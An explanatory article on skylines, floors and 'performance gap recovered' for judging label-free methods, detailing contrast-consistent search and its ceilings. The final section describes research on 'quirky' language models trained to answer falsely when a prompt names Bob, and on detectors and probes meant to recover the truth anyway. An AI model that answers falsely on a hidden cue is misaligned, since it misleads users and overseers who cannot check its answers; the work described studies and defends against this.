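# Supervised oracles and skylines as upper reference points for unsupervised methods

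## What a supervised upper reference is and how results are scored against it

In machine learning, a skyline is the score of a comparison method that has information the tested method lacks, usually the correct answers. Researchers also call it a ceiling, a topline or an upper bound. "Upper bound" is too strong a name, because a skyline comes from one particular experiment and other methods sometimes beat it.

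Skylines are useful in one area of AI safety research where methods have to work without correct answers. Some of these methods search inside a language model for a signal that separates true statements from false ones. Contrast-consistent search, an early example, compares a statement with its negation. Other methods train or steer a model to give its best answers. Researchers avoid labels because people may want models to help with work that people cannot check themselves. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) describes a superhuman model that writes a billion lines of complicated code, which no human could supervise reliably.

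Researchers still need labels to test a label-free method, so they use a dataset with gold labels, which are the labels the study treats as correct even if some are wrong. They hide these labels from the method during training, then use them to score its output. They can also give the labels to a comparison method and record its score. That score is a supervised oracle, a skyline that depends on labels nobody would have in the situation the label-free method is meant for.

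### Why 71% means little by itself

Suppose a label-free method sorts true statements from false ones with 71% accuracy. If half the statements are true, guessing gets 50%, so the method does 21 points better. If 70% of them are true, answering "true" every time gets 70%, so the method does only one point better. It is just as important to know how accurate a comparable method would be with access to the labels. If it would reach 73%, the label-free method has almost nothing left to gain, but if it would reach 95%, there is much more room for improvement.

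The floor is the score of the simple method from which improvement counts, and the headroom is the distance between the floor and the skyline. Computational linguists needed both ideas long before there were language models to probe. Gale, Church and Yarowsky (1992), in *Estimating Upper and Lower Bounds on the Performance of Word-Sense Disambiguation Programs*, were working on the problem of deciding which meaning a word has in a given sentence. Published programs scored 70 to 72% on the word "interest", and there was no agreed way to tell whether that was good. Their floor was a rule that ignores the sentence and always picks the word's commonest sense. On "interest" the rule gets 60%, so 72% was a real gain. On "issue" it gets 96%, and Yarowsky's own program, at 94%, did worse than a rule that never reads the sentence. (The floor was a generous one. They let the rule look at the test set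 to find out which sense was commonest.)

Gale and his co-authors used the rate at which human judges agree with one another as the upper bound, reasoning that a program can't be measured more precisely than judges can mark it. This nearly made the comparison unworkable, because nine people who sorted example sentences by sense in an earlier experiment by Julia Jorgensen had agreed only 68% of the time, while always choosing the most common sense averaged 75% on ambiguous words. Gale and his co-authors therefore changed the task, asking judges to decide whether a word had the same sense in two lines of text. Five judges working through 82 pairs agreed with the majority 96.8% of the time, which left room to score programs between the baseline and the upper bound. The paper calls this room "dynamic range". But the new upper bound applies to an easier question than Jorgensen's, and the 29 extra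 points came from the design of the experiment.

Headroom can also vanish when every model scores near the maximum. The research group EleutherAI compared a small model, a larger model trained on the small model's answers, and a copy of the larger model trained on the true labels. On four of 25 datasets, all three scored above 0.999 out of 1. EleutherAI left those four out of its other results because there was no gap left to close.

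### Floors and measures for language models

For a language model, the usual lower reference point is prompting. Zero-shot prompting gives the model the question without solved examples, while few-shot prompting puts a few solved examples before the question. If those examples have gold labels, the few-shot prompt contains some supervision, so a label-free method that only matches its score may have done rather well.

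EleutherAI's scores are AUROC values, a common alternative to accuracy. AUROC is the chance that a classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It doesn't depend on the threshold that separates "yes" from "no", so a classifier that ranks examples well but has a badly placed threshold can have a high AUROC and poor accuracy. Headroom on one measure therefore doesn't indicate headroom on the other, and the floor, method and skyline all have to use the same measure.

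### Three kinds of skyline

Skylines for language models differ in what gets the labels, and so in what they estimate.

As a language model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that takes these numbers as input. For a label-free probe that reads one layer's activations, the natural comparison is a probe of the same shape, trained on the same layer with gold labels. The supervised probe's score estimates how much of the answer is linearly readable from that layer. It does not show whether the model uses the information, or whether a method could find it without labels. Versteegh, Thiollière and colleagues made the same point about speech in *The Zero Resource Speech Challenge 2015* (2015). Categories that are easy to separate with labelled examples can be impossible to tell apart without them, so they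 refused to grade label-free systems by training a classifier on their output.

**A skyline can train the same model in the same way on gold labels.** This kind applies when the label-free method is itself a form of fine-tuning, which is further training that changes a model's weights to suit a task. The skyline estimates how well the training recipe could do with correct labels, so the method's shortfall below it is the performance lost to imperfect ones. EleutherAI's ceiling is of this kind. Its larger model was Llama 3 8B, and both copies were trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. The ceiling is therefore specific to LoRA training on that model with those settings, and a different recipe might have taken the same model higher.

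The **full fine-tuning** skyline updates all the model's weights, using as many gold labels as the researchers can find. It estimates what the model can be trained to do, including things it learns during the training. A model that knows little about some country's tax law will know much more after training on ten thousand labelled tax questions, so its score will rise for a reason unrelated to what it knew before. Full fine-tuning can therefore be too high a reference for a method that tries to draw out existing knowledge. Such a method may score lower even if it draws out everything the model already knew.

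The choice of skyline can change how good a result looks. Suppose the floor is 60%, a label-free probe gets 78%, a supervised probe gets 80% and full fine-tuning gets 90%. The label-free probe closes nine tenths of the gap between the floor and the supervised probe, but only six tenths of the gap between the floor and full fine-tuning. Both figures are correct, but either one is incomplete unless the paper names the skyline it used.

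### The share of the gap

Those fractions come from a simple formula:

gap recovered = (method − floor) / (skyline − floor)

Many papers call this "performance gap recovered" (PGR). A PGR of 0 means the method did no better than the floor, and 1 means it matched the skyline. If the floor is 60, the method scores 72 and the skyline is 80, the method gained 12 of a possible 20 points, so its PGR is 0.6. In the table below, the method always scores 72 and only the references change.

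| Floor | Method | Skyline | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 72 | 80 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 72 | 80 | 0.73 |
| 68 | 72 | 80 | 0.33 |
| 60 | 72 | 76 | 0.75 |
| 60 | 72 | 90 | 0.40 |
| 60 | 72 | 70 | 1.20 |

A researcher can deliberately inflate a method's score by choosing a low floor or a weak skyline, or do so unintentionally by tuning the skyline badly. In the last row, the method beat its skyline, but a reader cannot tell from the ratio whether the method was excellent or the skyline was poor.

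*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) used this calculation before it had its current name. The paper trained image classifiers on labelled pictures of one kind (the source) for use on unlabelled pictures of another kind (the target). Its method adds a second classifier trained to distinguish source from target pictures, and trains the network's internal features to make that classifier fail, so that what the network learns from the source carries over to the target. The floor was the accuracy of a network trained on the source alone, and the skyline was that of a network trained on the target with its labels revealed. With plain handwritten digits as the source and digits blended into colour photographs as the target, the floor was 57.5% and the skyline was 98.9%. The method reached 81.5%, closing 57.9% of the gap. On three other pairs of datasets,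 it closed 66.1%, 29.3% and 56.7% of the gap.

The largest of the four shares, 66.1%, comes from the smallest improvement, from 86.7% to 90.5%, because the skyline there was only 92.4%. The blended digits improved by 24 points but had a lower share. The ratio also becomes unstable when the headroom is very small, since a point of noise in any of the three scores can change it a lot.

A method can also recover a good share of the gap and still score poorly. In one experiment by Lang and colleagues, a 14-billion-parameter model learned to judge answers to science questions from labels that a weaker model had produced. The floor was the weaker model's own accuracy. With GPT-2 as the weaker model, the floor was 64.7% and the student reached 77.9%. With a stronger supervisor, the floor was 83.8% and the student reached 88.1%. The skyline was 93.4% both times, so the gap recovered was 46% and 45%.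 The students are practically equal on that measure, although the first makes nearly twice as many mistakes. The ratio can also be negative. On a reading-comprehension dataset in the same study, one training variant scored 61.0% against a floor of 64.9%, for a gap recovered of about −16%. Papers should therefore print the floor, the method's score and the skyline next to the ratio.

### Why a skyline is not a bound

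A skyline is the score of one particular classifier, trained on a limited number of labels and tuned for a limited time. Unlike with a mathematical upper bound, another method could exceed it.

In the Zero Resource Speech Challenge, entrants build systems that learn the sounds of a language from raw recordings with no transcripts. The organisers test each system on sets of three clips, for instance two of "beg" and one of "bag", and count an error when the system's representation places a "beg" nearer to the "bag" than to the other "beg". Guessing gives 50% errors. In 2015 the floor was a standard set of acoustic features, and the topline was a speech recogniser trained with transcripts. When the clips came from different speakers, the error rate in English was 28.1% for the floor and 16.0% for the topline. In Xitsonga, a language of southern Africa, it was 33.8% for the floor and 4.5% for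 the topline. Versteegh and colleagues expected entries to score between the two, "although it may be possible to reach the topline".

By 2018 a label-free system had passed the English topline, as *Multilingual and Unsupervised Subword Modeling for Zero-Resource Languages* (2018) records. The next round of the challenge, which Dunbar, Cao and colleagues (2017) report in *The Zero Resource Speech Challenge 2017*, had already produced a similar case. On the two languages kept secret from entrants, the best label-free system averaged 9.16% errors, against 18.84% for the floor and 7.19% for the topline, a gap recovered of 0.83. That average combines very different results for German and Wolof. For single speakers in the longest German recordings, the system made 5.3% errors and the topline 7.0%, a gap recovered of about 1.3. On the same measure in Wolof, the figures were 8.4% and 3.4%, a gap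 recovered of about 0.5. A later system, described in *The effectiveness of unsupervised subword modeling with autoregressive and cross-lingual phone-aware networks* (2020), passed the 2017 English topline after training on untranscribed English speech, with help from a recogniser for another language.

A supervised reference can score worse than the baseline. In English, the 2019 topline recogniser's written-out sounds had a 29.85% error rate, compared with 25.01% for the plain acoustic features. *The Zero Resource Speech Challenge 2019* (Dunbar, Algayres and colleagues, 2019) attributes this to a supervised model that was "fairly simple". A recogniser with knowledge of whole words would have scored higher, but the organisers restricted it to single sounds because the entrants had to work with units of that size. This choice is reasonable, but making a skyline more like the method under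 test weakens its claim to be a limit even as it makes the comparison fairer.

The number of labels matters too. Ganin and Lempitsky call their skyline an upper bound provided that labelled target data are abundant. In a side experiment, a network trained only on 1,280 labelled images of real traffic signs made clearly more errors than one that also learned from synthetic signs. Some labelled probes do worse than label-free ones, and a probe's score also depends on the layer and the strength of regularisation (a penalty that keeps the classifier simple). EleutherAI varied both and found middle layers slightly better than early or late ones. Its probes learned from a weak model's labels, but there is no obvious reason why gold-label probes would be unaffected.

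Even a thorough search for the best settings gives a ceiling only for that search. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, estimate the best score that any prompt could get from a model. They collect small pieces of instruction that change the model's behaviour, combine the useful ones, and use how often the same pieces recur to estimate how many they have yet to find. Their prompts beat those of earlier optimisers by up to 14%, so the earlier best prompts would have set the ceiling too low. They warn that their own estimate is also limited, since it covers only what their sampling could still find and leaves out, for example, changes of tone.

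Flawed gold labels can also lower a supervised reference score. Supervised systems for word-sense disambiguation, the task that Gale and his co-authors worked on, stayed between about 79% and 83% for years, and a good part of that plateau was due to the gold labels. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) used current language models to relabel the standard training corpus, then retrained three of the older systems without changing their design. All three improved by several points on test sets that had not been relabelled. Training on machine-made labels can even beat training on gold ones. In a speech recognition test across several languages, *Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets* (2026) found that systems combining ordinary fine-tuning on machine transcripts with reinforcement learning matched or outperformed their counterparts trained on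 human transcripts.

A skyline is easy to confuse with two other quantities, the lowest possible error and human accuracy. The lowest possible error is the error a perfect classifier would still make because some inputs do not settle the answer. If a sentence leaves it open whether "bank" means a riverside or a company, no amount of training will help. A skyline usually falls short of that limit by an unknown amount, and an experiment can raise the skyline without showing how much room is left. Human accuracy depends on who the humans are and what they have to decide. On the hard cases in the study by Philippov and colleagues, three professional lexicographers had an agreement score of only 0.54, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. When the researchers merged the dictionary's finest distinctions into broader senses, the experts' agreement and the models' accuracy both rose.

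## Contrast-consistent search and its logistic regression ceiling

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a probe to tell true statements from false ones without any labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They worried that a model trained to imitate people would repeat their mistakes, and that a model trained to please human raters would make errors the raters couldn't spot. They hoped to avoid both problems by reading the answer from the model's activations instead of its outputs.

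The paper's main result is that CCS beats zero-shot prompting by 4 percentage points on average. The row marked "Ceiling" in the same table is for a logistic regression classifier trained with the correct answers, which scores 12.5 points higher than CCS.

### How CCS works

CCS relies on the rule that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. It looks for a direction in the model's activations that follows this rule. Most other things a model might represent about a text, such as its tone or topic, don't have to follow it.

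Contrast-consistent search starts with contrast pairs. The researcher turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one ending in "Yes" (x⁺) and one ending in "No" (x⁻). One of them is true, and the researcher doesn't need to know which. For film reviews, the endings might be "Positive" and "Negative". The model processes each text, and the researcher records the activations at the last token, φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻).

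The two texts differ in truth, but they also differ in their final word, which is a much more obvious difference. A probe that only detected the final word would follow the rule of logic perfectly and be useless. CCS therefore subtracts the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and does the same separately for "No":

φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺  and  φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

Both groups now have the same average, which should remove most of the effect of the final word. The probe then turns each centred vector into a probability that the text is true:

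p(x) = σ(θ·φ̃(x) + b)

Here θ is the direction CCS is looking for, b is a constant, and σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts θ and b to minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all the pairs:

consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence loss = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving every text a probability of 0.5, so CCS also needs the confidence loss. That loss is zero when at least one of the two probabilities is 0, which a probe could achieve by giving every text a probability of 0. The sum of the two losses is low only when one text gets a probability near 1 and the other gets one near 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. An inconsistent pair such as 0.9 and 0.7 gives 0.85.

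Burns and colleagues train the probe ten times from random starting points and keep the run with the lowest loss, a choice that needs no labels. To answer a question, they average the two estimates that the answer is "Yes":

½ [p(x⁺) + (1 − p(x⁻))]

The answer is "Yes" if the average is above 0.5, which happens exactly when p(x⁺) is larger than p(x⁻). Because the sigmoid is increasing and b is the same for both texts, this is true exactly when θ·[φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻)] is positive. The answer therefore depends only on which side of a plane the difference between the two activation vectors falls. A CCS probe can answer correctly even when its probabilities are badly wrong, as long as it gives the true text the higher one.

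A probe that gives true texts 0.9 and false texts 0.1 has the same loss as a probe that does the reverse, so training separates the two groups but doesn't show which one is true. Burns and colleagues used labels to resolve this sign ambiguity.

### The models, the data and the ceiling

Burns and colleagues tested six language models: RoBERTa, DeBERTa, GPT-J, T5, UnifiedQA and T0. The ten datasets covered review sentiment, article topics, whether one sentence follows from another, story endings, yes-or-no questions and common sense. The team used 1,000 examples from each dataset except COPA, a story-completion set with only 500. They trained CCS on 60% of the examples, without labels, and tested it on the other 40%. Each dataset had about nine differently worded prompts, and the reported accuracies are averages over all of them. Unless they note otherwise, the activations come from the model's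 last layer.

The baseline is zero-shot prompting, which takes whichever of the two labels the model finds more probable as the answer. Models often favour one label regardless of the question, so Burns and colleagues also tested a calibrated version, which sets the threshold so that half the predictions fall on each side. Calibration raises the average accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%.

Neither floor is entirely unsupervised. An even split is the right target only because the researchers had balanced the datasets, and balancing them takes labels. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* points out that CCS has the same advantage, since all its training sets in the original paper were balanced too. RoBERTa and DeBERTa can't easily answer such questions without fine-tuning, so Burns and colleagues first fine-tuned both on a labelled dataset for judging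 whether one sentence follows from another. They used the same fine-tuned models for CCS.

The ceiling is logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. It gets the centred activations of both texts in each pair, along with the correct answers for the training questions. Logistic regression can learn separate weights for the "Yes" text and the "No" text, while CCS has to use the same θ for both. Logistic regression can therefore reproduce any CCS answer rule by using θ for the "Yes" text and −θ for the "No" text. With unlimited labels, it should do at least about as well as CCS.

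With 600 labelled questions there is no such guarantee. GPT-J's activation vectors have 4,096 numbers each, so logistic regression must fit 8,192 weights and could easily overfit the training set. In an appendix, Burns and colleagues caption the results "the ceiling of all possible methods", which is too strong. For T5 and UnifiedQA, CCS did better on middle layers than on the final ones, so performance on the last layer isn't an upper limit for the whole model.

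### How much of the gap CCS recovered

The table lists the accuracies, in percent, that Burns and colleagues report. The headroom and the gap recovered are calculated from those accuracies. The floor is calibrated zero-shot prompting.

| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Logistic regression | Headroom | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 | 15.5 | −0.14 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 | 9.8 | 0.22 |
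| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 | 22.1 | 0.26 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 | 25.8 | 0.49 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 | 9.4 | 0.18 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 | 0.0 | undefined |
| Mean without T0 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 | 16.5 | 0.24 |

On average, CCS gained 4 points, about a quarter of the 16.5-point gap between the baseline and the logistic regression ceiling.

Much of the average gain also comes from one model, T5. CCS improved T5 by 12.7 points, more than its gains on DeBERTa, GPT-J and UnifiedQA combined, and it made RoBERTa worse. Without T5, the average gain is less than 2 points and the gap recovered is 0.13.

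Burns and colleagues leave T0 out of their averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets, including some of the test questions. As a result, zero-shot prompting does as well as logistic regression on T0, and CCS is 12.9 points below both. The gap between prompting and logistic regression is zero, so the fraction of it that CCS recovers is undefined. With the ceiling of 90.7% given in the first version of the paper, which was later corrected by 0.2 points, the fraction would be −64.5.

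The share of the gap that CCS recovers depends on the floor as much as the ceiling. CCS recovered 0.40 of the gap when the floor was plain zero-shot prompting (62.8%) and 0.63 when it was chance (50%). Calibrated zero-shot prompting (67.2%) is the right floor for testing whether reading activations gives better answers than asking the model. It is less useful for testing whether CCS training found a signal in the activations, because a probe that learned nothing wouldn't score 67.2%.

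CCS improved accuracy and was also less sensitive to how the researchers worded the question. The standard deviation across prompts was 3.2 points for CCS, compared with 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot.

CCS also helps more when the model's outputs are poor. Burns and colleagues put a series of absurd answers in front of each question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. Most of the models were little affected, but UnifiedQA's calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%, and logistic regression from 89.8% to 90.1%. The share of the gap between zero-shot and logistic regression that CCS recovered rose from 0.18 to 0.67, mostly because zero-shot accuracy fell. Correct answers in front of the question had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar format may have lowered accuracy more than the false content did, which makes the experiment weaker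 evidence about falsehood. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023) extends the idea to models trained to give false answers.

Another test used a version of DeBERTa without the extra fine-tuning and put the label in the middle of the prompt, where the model's final output should carry little information. On Amazon reviews, zero-shot prompting got 71.6% accuracy and CCS got 93.7%. This is good evidence that CCS doesn't just copy the model's output, though it comes from one easy dataset.

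### How labels enter the score

CCS training uses no labels, but scoring does. To resolve the sign ambiguity, Burns and colleagues calculated test accuracy with each sign and reported the higher result. A CCS probe therefore cannot score below 50%, while zero-shot prompting can.

Choosing the better sign only slightly raises the score of a probe that has learned nothing. If the probe guesses at random on 400 test questions, it will get 200 right on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and will typically be about 8 away from 200. Choosing the better sign turns any count below 200 into one equally far above it, so the expected score is 52%. On COPA, which has 200 test questions, it is nearly 53%.

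Two points are small next to the 21 by which CCS beats chance, but they are half of its 4-point lead over calibrated zero-shot. The bonus shrinks as a probe gets better, so half the lead isn't necessarily an artefact. A probe that is clearly above 50% on a dataset would get the same sign from almost any sample of labels, so the bonus matters mainly on the datasets where CCS fails. In a companion essay, *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits*, Burns acknowledges that CCS occasionally does no better than chance.

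Choosing the sign takes few labels because there are only two options. If a probe is right 71% of the time with the correct sign, 15 labelled questions are enough to identify that sign about 96% of the time. The objection is more about where the labels come from than how many are needed. Labels from the test set give the probe a small unfair advantage, and for questions that nobody can answer, even 15 labels may not exist.

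Burns and colleagues suggest a way to do without them. Suppose the probe puts "cats are mammals" in one group and "Paris is in Spain" in the other. Whichever group is the true one, exactly one of these statements is true, so "cats are mammals and Paris is in Spain" must be false. A researcher can give the model this combined claim, and the group it lands in is the false one. This works only if the model represents combined claims well, and Burns and colleagues didn't use it in their evaluations. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang used this kind of logic in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* to make CCS fully unsupervised.

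Most later work has kept using labels to choose the sign. EleutherAI's follow-up to CCS used labelled examples. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting statements that a model has made up, uses the training labels, which at least avoids using the test labels. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) chose whichever sign gave the higher AUROC. They also read activations from the layer where CCS had worked best on an unmodified set of maths problems.

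Choosing the layer by its score can inflate results more than choosing the sign. If 32 layers gave 32 unrelated random probes, the best one, with its better sign, would score about 56% on 400 questions. Real layers resemble their neighbours, so the effect is smaller in practice. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports the highest CCS accuracy over all layers and both signs. On Alpaca, one of its three benchmarks, that accuracy was still only 53.0%.

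### Random probes as a floor

In his companion essay, Burns wrote that before this work it wasn't clear to him that anyone could classify statements from unlabelled activations better than chance. This makes 50% the natural floor, but a probe with random weights can score far above that if its sign is chosen the same way.

An outside researcher tested this in 2023, using a modified version of the paper's code. The re-analysis covered two of the six models, UnifiedQA and GPT-J, and only datasets where a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy. The researcher scored CCS probes with their random starting weights, before any training. On some of the easier datasets, these random probes averaged 75%. CCS did better, but its margin over them was much smaller than its margin over 50%.

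A random direction can do this well because of the way CCS answers questions. As the algebra above showed, the answer depends only on the difference between the two activation vectors in a pair. Suppose that some share v of the variation in these differences lies along a single direction that tracks the truth, and that the rest is bell-shaped noise spread thinly over thousands of other directions. A random probe picks up only a little of the truth direction, but it also picks up only a little of the noise. If the researcher then chooses the better sign, its average accuracy is

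½ + arcsin(√v) / π

This average is exactly 75% if the truth direction has half the variation, and about 60% if it has a tenth. Without the choice of sign, it would be 50% in both cases, because every random direction has an opposite that reverses all its answers. Choosing the sign therefore adds 25 points to an untrained probe in the first case, compared with about 2 points for pure noise. Real activations are messier, but the example shows that a random probe's score mostly measures how prominent the truth is in the contrast pairs.

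Burns agreed that random probes are a good baseline, but he disagreed about the size of the margin. He pointed out that going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts the errors to a fifth. He also doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets, because UnifiedQA was trained heavily on question answering, which should make truth unusually prominent in its activations. He remembered seeing near-random results when he once tried something similar in a narrow setting.

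The re-analysis's choice of datasets supports him on this. Its 90% requirement ensures there is something for CCS to find, but it also selects the datasets where a random probe is most likely to find it. In the original experiment, logistic regression averaged 83.7% over five models and only 78.1% on GPT-J, so much of that data wouldn't have qualified. This means 75% can't simply be used as the floor for the original table.

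The fraction of the gap that CCS recovers depends heavily on the baseline, though. Measured from chance, CCS recovers 0.63 of the gap in the original experiment. Measured from random probes, it would have recovered 0.47 if they averaged 60% across the experiment, or 0.33 if they averaged 65%. The original paper has no random-probe results, so the true figure is unknown. Canavan and colleagues now include a random probe as a baseline and a supervised probe as a ceiling. The random probe and CCS are both scored with whichever sign gives higher accuracy, so the choice of sign favors neither.

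### Many directions and a poor test loss

The same re-analysis gives reasons to doubt that the model represents truth along a single direction for CCS to find, even when CCS's accuracy is close to a supervised ceiling. It trained a series of CCS probes, each required to be at right angles to all the earlier ones, and average accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds. For a UnifiedQA probe trained on all the datasets together, removing the first direction lowered accuracy from 92% to 91%.

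This could mean that the model has many different truth-like features, which would make it hard to identify the one that corresponds to what the model believes. Burns thought it more likely that the probes were repeatedly finding the same feature. If every true statement sat at the point (1, 1, …, 1) and every false one at (−1, −1, …, −1), each coordinate would be a perfect classifier at right angles to all the others, yet they would all give the same answers. Two probes that are each 91% accurate can disagree on at most 18% of questions, so the probes must mostly agree on these datasets. The worry is about questions where the truth differs from common human opinion, and ordinary benchmarks contain few of those.

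The re-analysis also removed the direction from the average false statement to the average true one. Both CCS and supervised probes then dropped to about 50%. The same drop can occur in artificial data with two separate features that both predict the answer, so it doesn't establish that truth has a single direction that CCS partly misses. The result may have more to do with geometry than with language models.

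The probes also often violate the logic that CCS is supposed to enforce. A probe that ignores its input and gives every text a probability of 0.4 has a loss of 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.2. On test questions, trained CCS probes sometimes had a higher loss than that. They often gave high probabilities to both "Yes" and "No", such as 0.9 and 0.7, or low probabilities to both. They still answered many of these questions correctly, because the answer depends only on which text gets the higher probability.

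Burns replied that accuracy matters more than loss. He also thought the difference between training and test data mattered less for an unsupervised method, since the hard questions people care about can be part of the training data. He did accept one correction, to the caption of the paper's first figure, which plots a neat separation between true and false answers on COPA. The original caption omitted the fact that these were training examples, and the current version includes it.

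In one experiment, adding a phrase such as "That's right!" after the answer sometimes made CCS much less accurate on GPT-J's last layer. Logistic regression still did well there, so the information was still linearly readable and CCS had failed to find it. Without the supervised probe for comparison, the drop in accuracy could easily have been mistaken for a loss of information in that layer. CCS was more robust on activations from eight layers earlier, and UnifiedQA didn't have the problem at either layer.

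### How much comes from the contrast pairs

CCS combines contrast pairs with a loss that enforces consistency between them. Burns and colleagues also tested two simpler methods that use the same pairs without that loss. Both start from the difference between the two centred vectors in each pair. One uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which these differences vary most, then sorts the questions by whether their differences fall above or below zero along it. The other looks for a direction along which the differences form two clumps.

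PCA averaged 70.1% accuracy and the clump search 70.2%, compared with 71.2% for CCS. The figures in the first version of the paper were slightly lower, at 69.2% and 69.8%, or 97% and 98% of CCS's accuracy. In 2023 another outside researcher argued from results like these that nearly all of CCS's performance came from the contrast pairs.

Those percentages make the methods look closer than they are, because random guessing would already get 70% of CCS's accuracy. PCA and the clump search each recover about 0.18 of the gap between calibrated zero-shot prompting and logistic regression, and CCS recovers 0.24. The special loss therefore accounts for about a quarter of CCS's gain over zero-shot prompting, since PCA and the clump search get the rest without it. In the first version's figures, PCA gets only half the gain. The argument still holds, but the "nearly all" claim depends on measuring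 accuracy from zero.

PCA isn't as different from CCS as it seems, either. Let A be a probe's raw score for the "Yes" text and B its score for the "No" text, before the sigmoid. PCA on the differences looks for the direction that maximises the variance of A − B, and EleutherAI points out what follows from a standard identity:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The first two terms are large when the scores are spread far from their average, which is similar to being confident. The last term increases the total when A tends to be high while B is low, which is similar to being consistent. PCA therefore optimizes for roughly the same properties as the CCS loss, and it can do so because the data already comes in opposing pairs.

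Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested the two terms of the CCS loss separately. They used a middle layer of Llama 2 7B and five datasets on which CCS works well, with average accuracies between 87% and 100%. Probes trained on the consistency loss alone averaged between 60% and 70%. The average rose to between 81% and 100% when they used only the confidence loss, which they had modified to treat a probability near 1 the same as one near 0. Consistency was the original motivation for CCS, but on these datasets the probes trained only on confidence were much more accurate.

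Their explanation is that a probe can be trivially consistent along a direction where the activations hardly vary, because every text then gets a probability near 0.5 and the two probabilities in each pair add up to about 1. The confidence loss pushes the probe away from these directions and towards ones where the activations vary a lot. In well-made contrast pairs, truth is usually one of the things that vary most.

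This also helps to explain why CCS is unreliable. Schouten and Bloem trained it on nine datasets with 30 random starting points each. When they read the activations at the answer token, it averaged 99% or more on three simple factual datasets, but only 59% on COPA and 54% on RTE, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. On SNLI, a dataset of everyday inferences, it averaged 71%, with a standard deviation of 14 points between starting points. They found that CCS struggles on the datasets whose contrast pairs fail to isolate a single feature. CCS may find a feature other than truth if that feature stands out more, as Canavan and colleagues found when they deliberately added distracting features.

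## Models trained to answer falsely and the share of the gap that probes recover

A label-free probe could easily track the answer a model is about to give instead of the truth. The two mostly agree on ordinary questions, so a high score doesn't show which one the probe tracks. Mallen, Brumley, Kharchenko and Belrose separated the two in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) by training models to give false answers on cue.

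The best probe was trained on easy questions that the model answered truthfully. On hard questions that the model answered falsely, it recovered 75% of the gap between a floor probe and a ceiling probe. CCS, trained on all the examples without labels, recovered 15%.

### Alice, Bob and the twelve datasets

Every prompt for a quirky model contains a name. The model has learned to answer correctly when the name is "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule when it is "Bob". The faulty rule gives the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. Each question therefore has two labels, the true one and Bob's.

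Five of the 12 datasets are arithmetic: addition, subtraction, multiplication, modular addition and squaring. The others cover capital cities, the hemispheres and populations of cities, who wrote particular books, science questions, sentiment, and whether one sentence follows from another.

Mallen and colleagues also gave each question a difficulty score and set apart the easiest and hardest quarters. In the main test, they train a probe on Alice's easy questions and test whether it gives the true answers to Bob's hard ones. Alice's easy questions stand for cases where people can check the answer and have reason to trust the model, while Bob's hard ones stand for cases where people can't check the answer and have no such reason.

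A probe trained on Alice's questions could have learned to track either the correct answer or the model's output, because the two are the same there. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a later paper on truth probes, calls such probes "underspecified". The correct answer and the output differ only in Bob's contexts. There, the probes of Mallen and colleagues usually gave the correct answer in middle layers but sometimes followed the output in later layers.

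The order in which such models learn may help explain why their middle layers still represent the truth. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained newer models on modified versions of the datasets. The models often learned to answer correctly first and only later to answer differently for Bob.

Johnston and colleagues also found a weakness in the original design, which used the same two names throughout. They were testing detectors that learn what Alice's easy questions look like inside the model and then flag anything unusual. Such a detector could do well just by detecting that the name wasn't "Alice". When they used 16 names for each character, detection on Mistral 7B got worse, or at least no better, on every dataset except modular addition. This is less of a problem for truth probes, because a probe trained only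 on Alice's questions is trained on one name, and both halves of a contrast pair contain the same name.

### Why the floor and the ceiling are both probes

The floor is the AUROC, against the true labels, of a probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's contexts. This probe learns to predict Bob's answers, so its score shows how well those answers alone predict the true labels. The ceiling is the score of a probe trained on the true labels in Alice's contexts. It shows how well a probe can predict the truth when the model also gives the true answer.

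A gap recovered of 0 therefore means that a probe did no better than one that repeats Bob's answers, not that it was guessing. If Bob is wrong more often than right, the floor can fall below 0.5, and a probe that guesses at random recovers part of the gap. With a floor of 0.3 and a ceiling of 0.9, guessing would recover a third.

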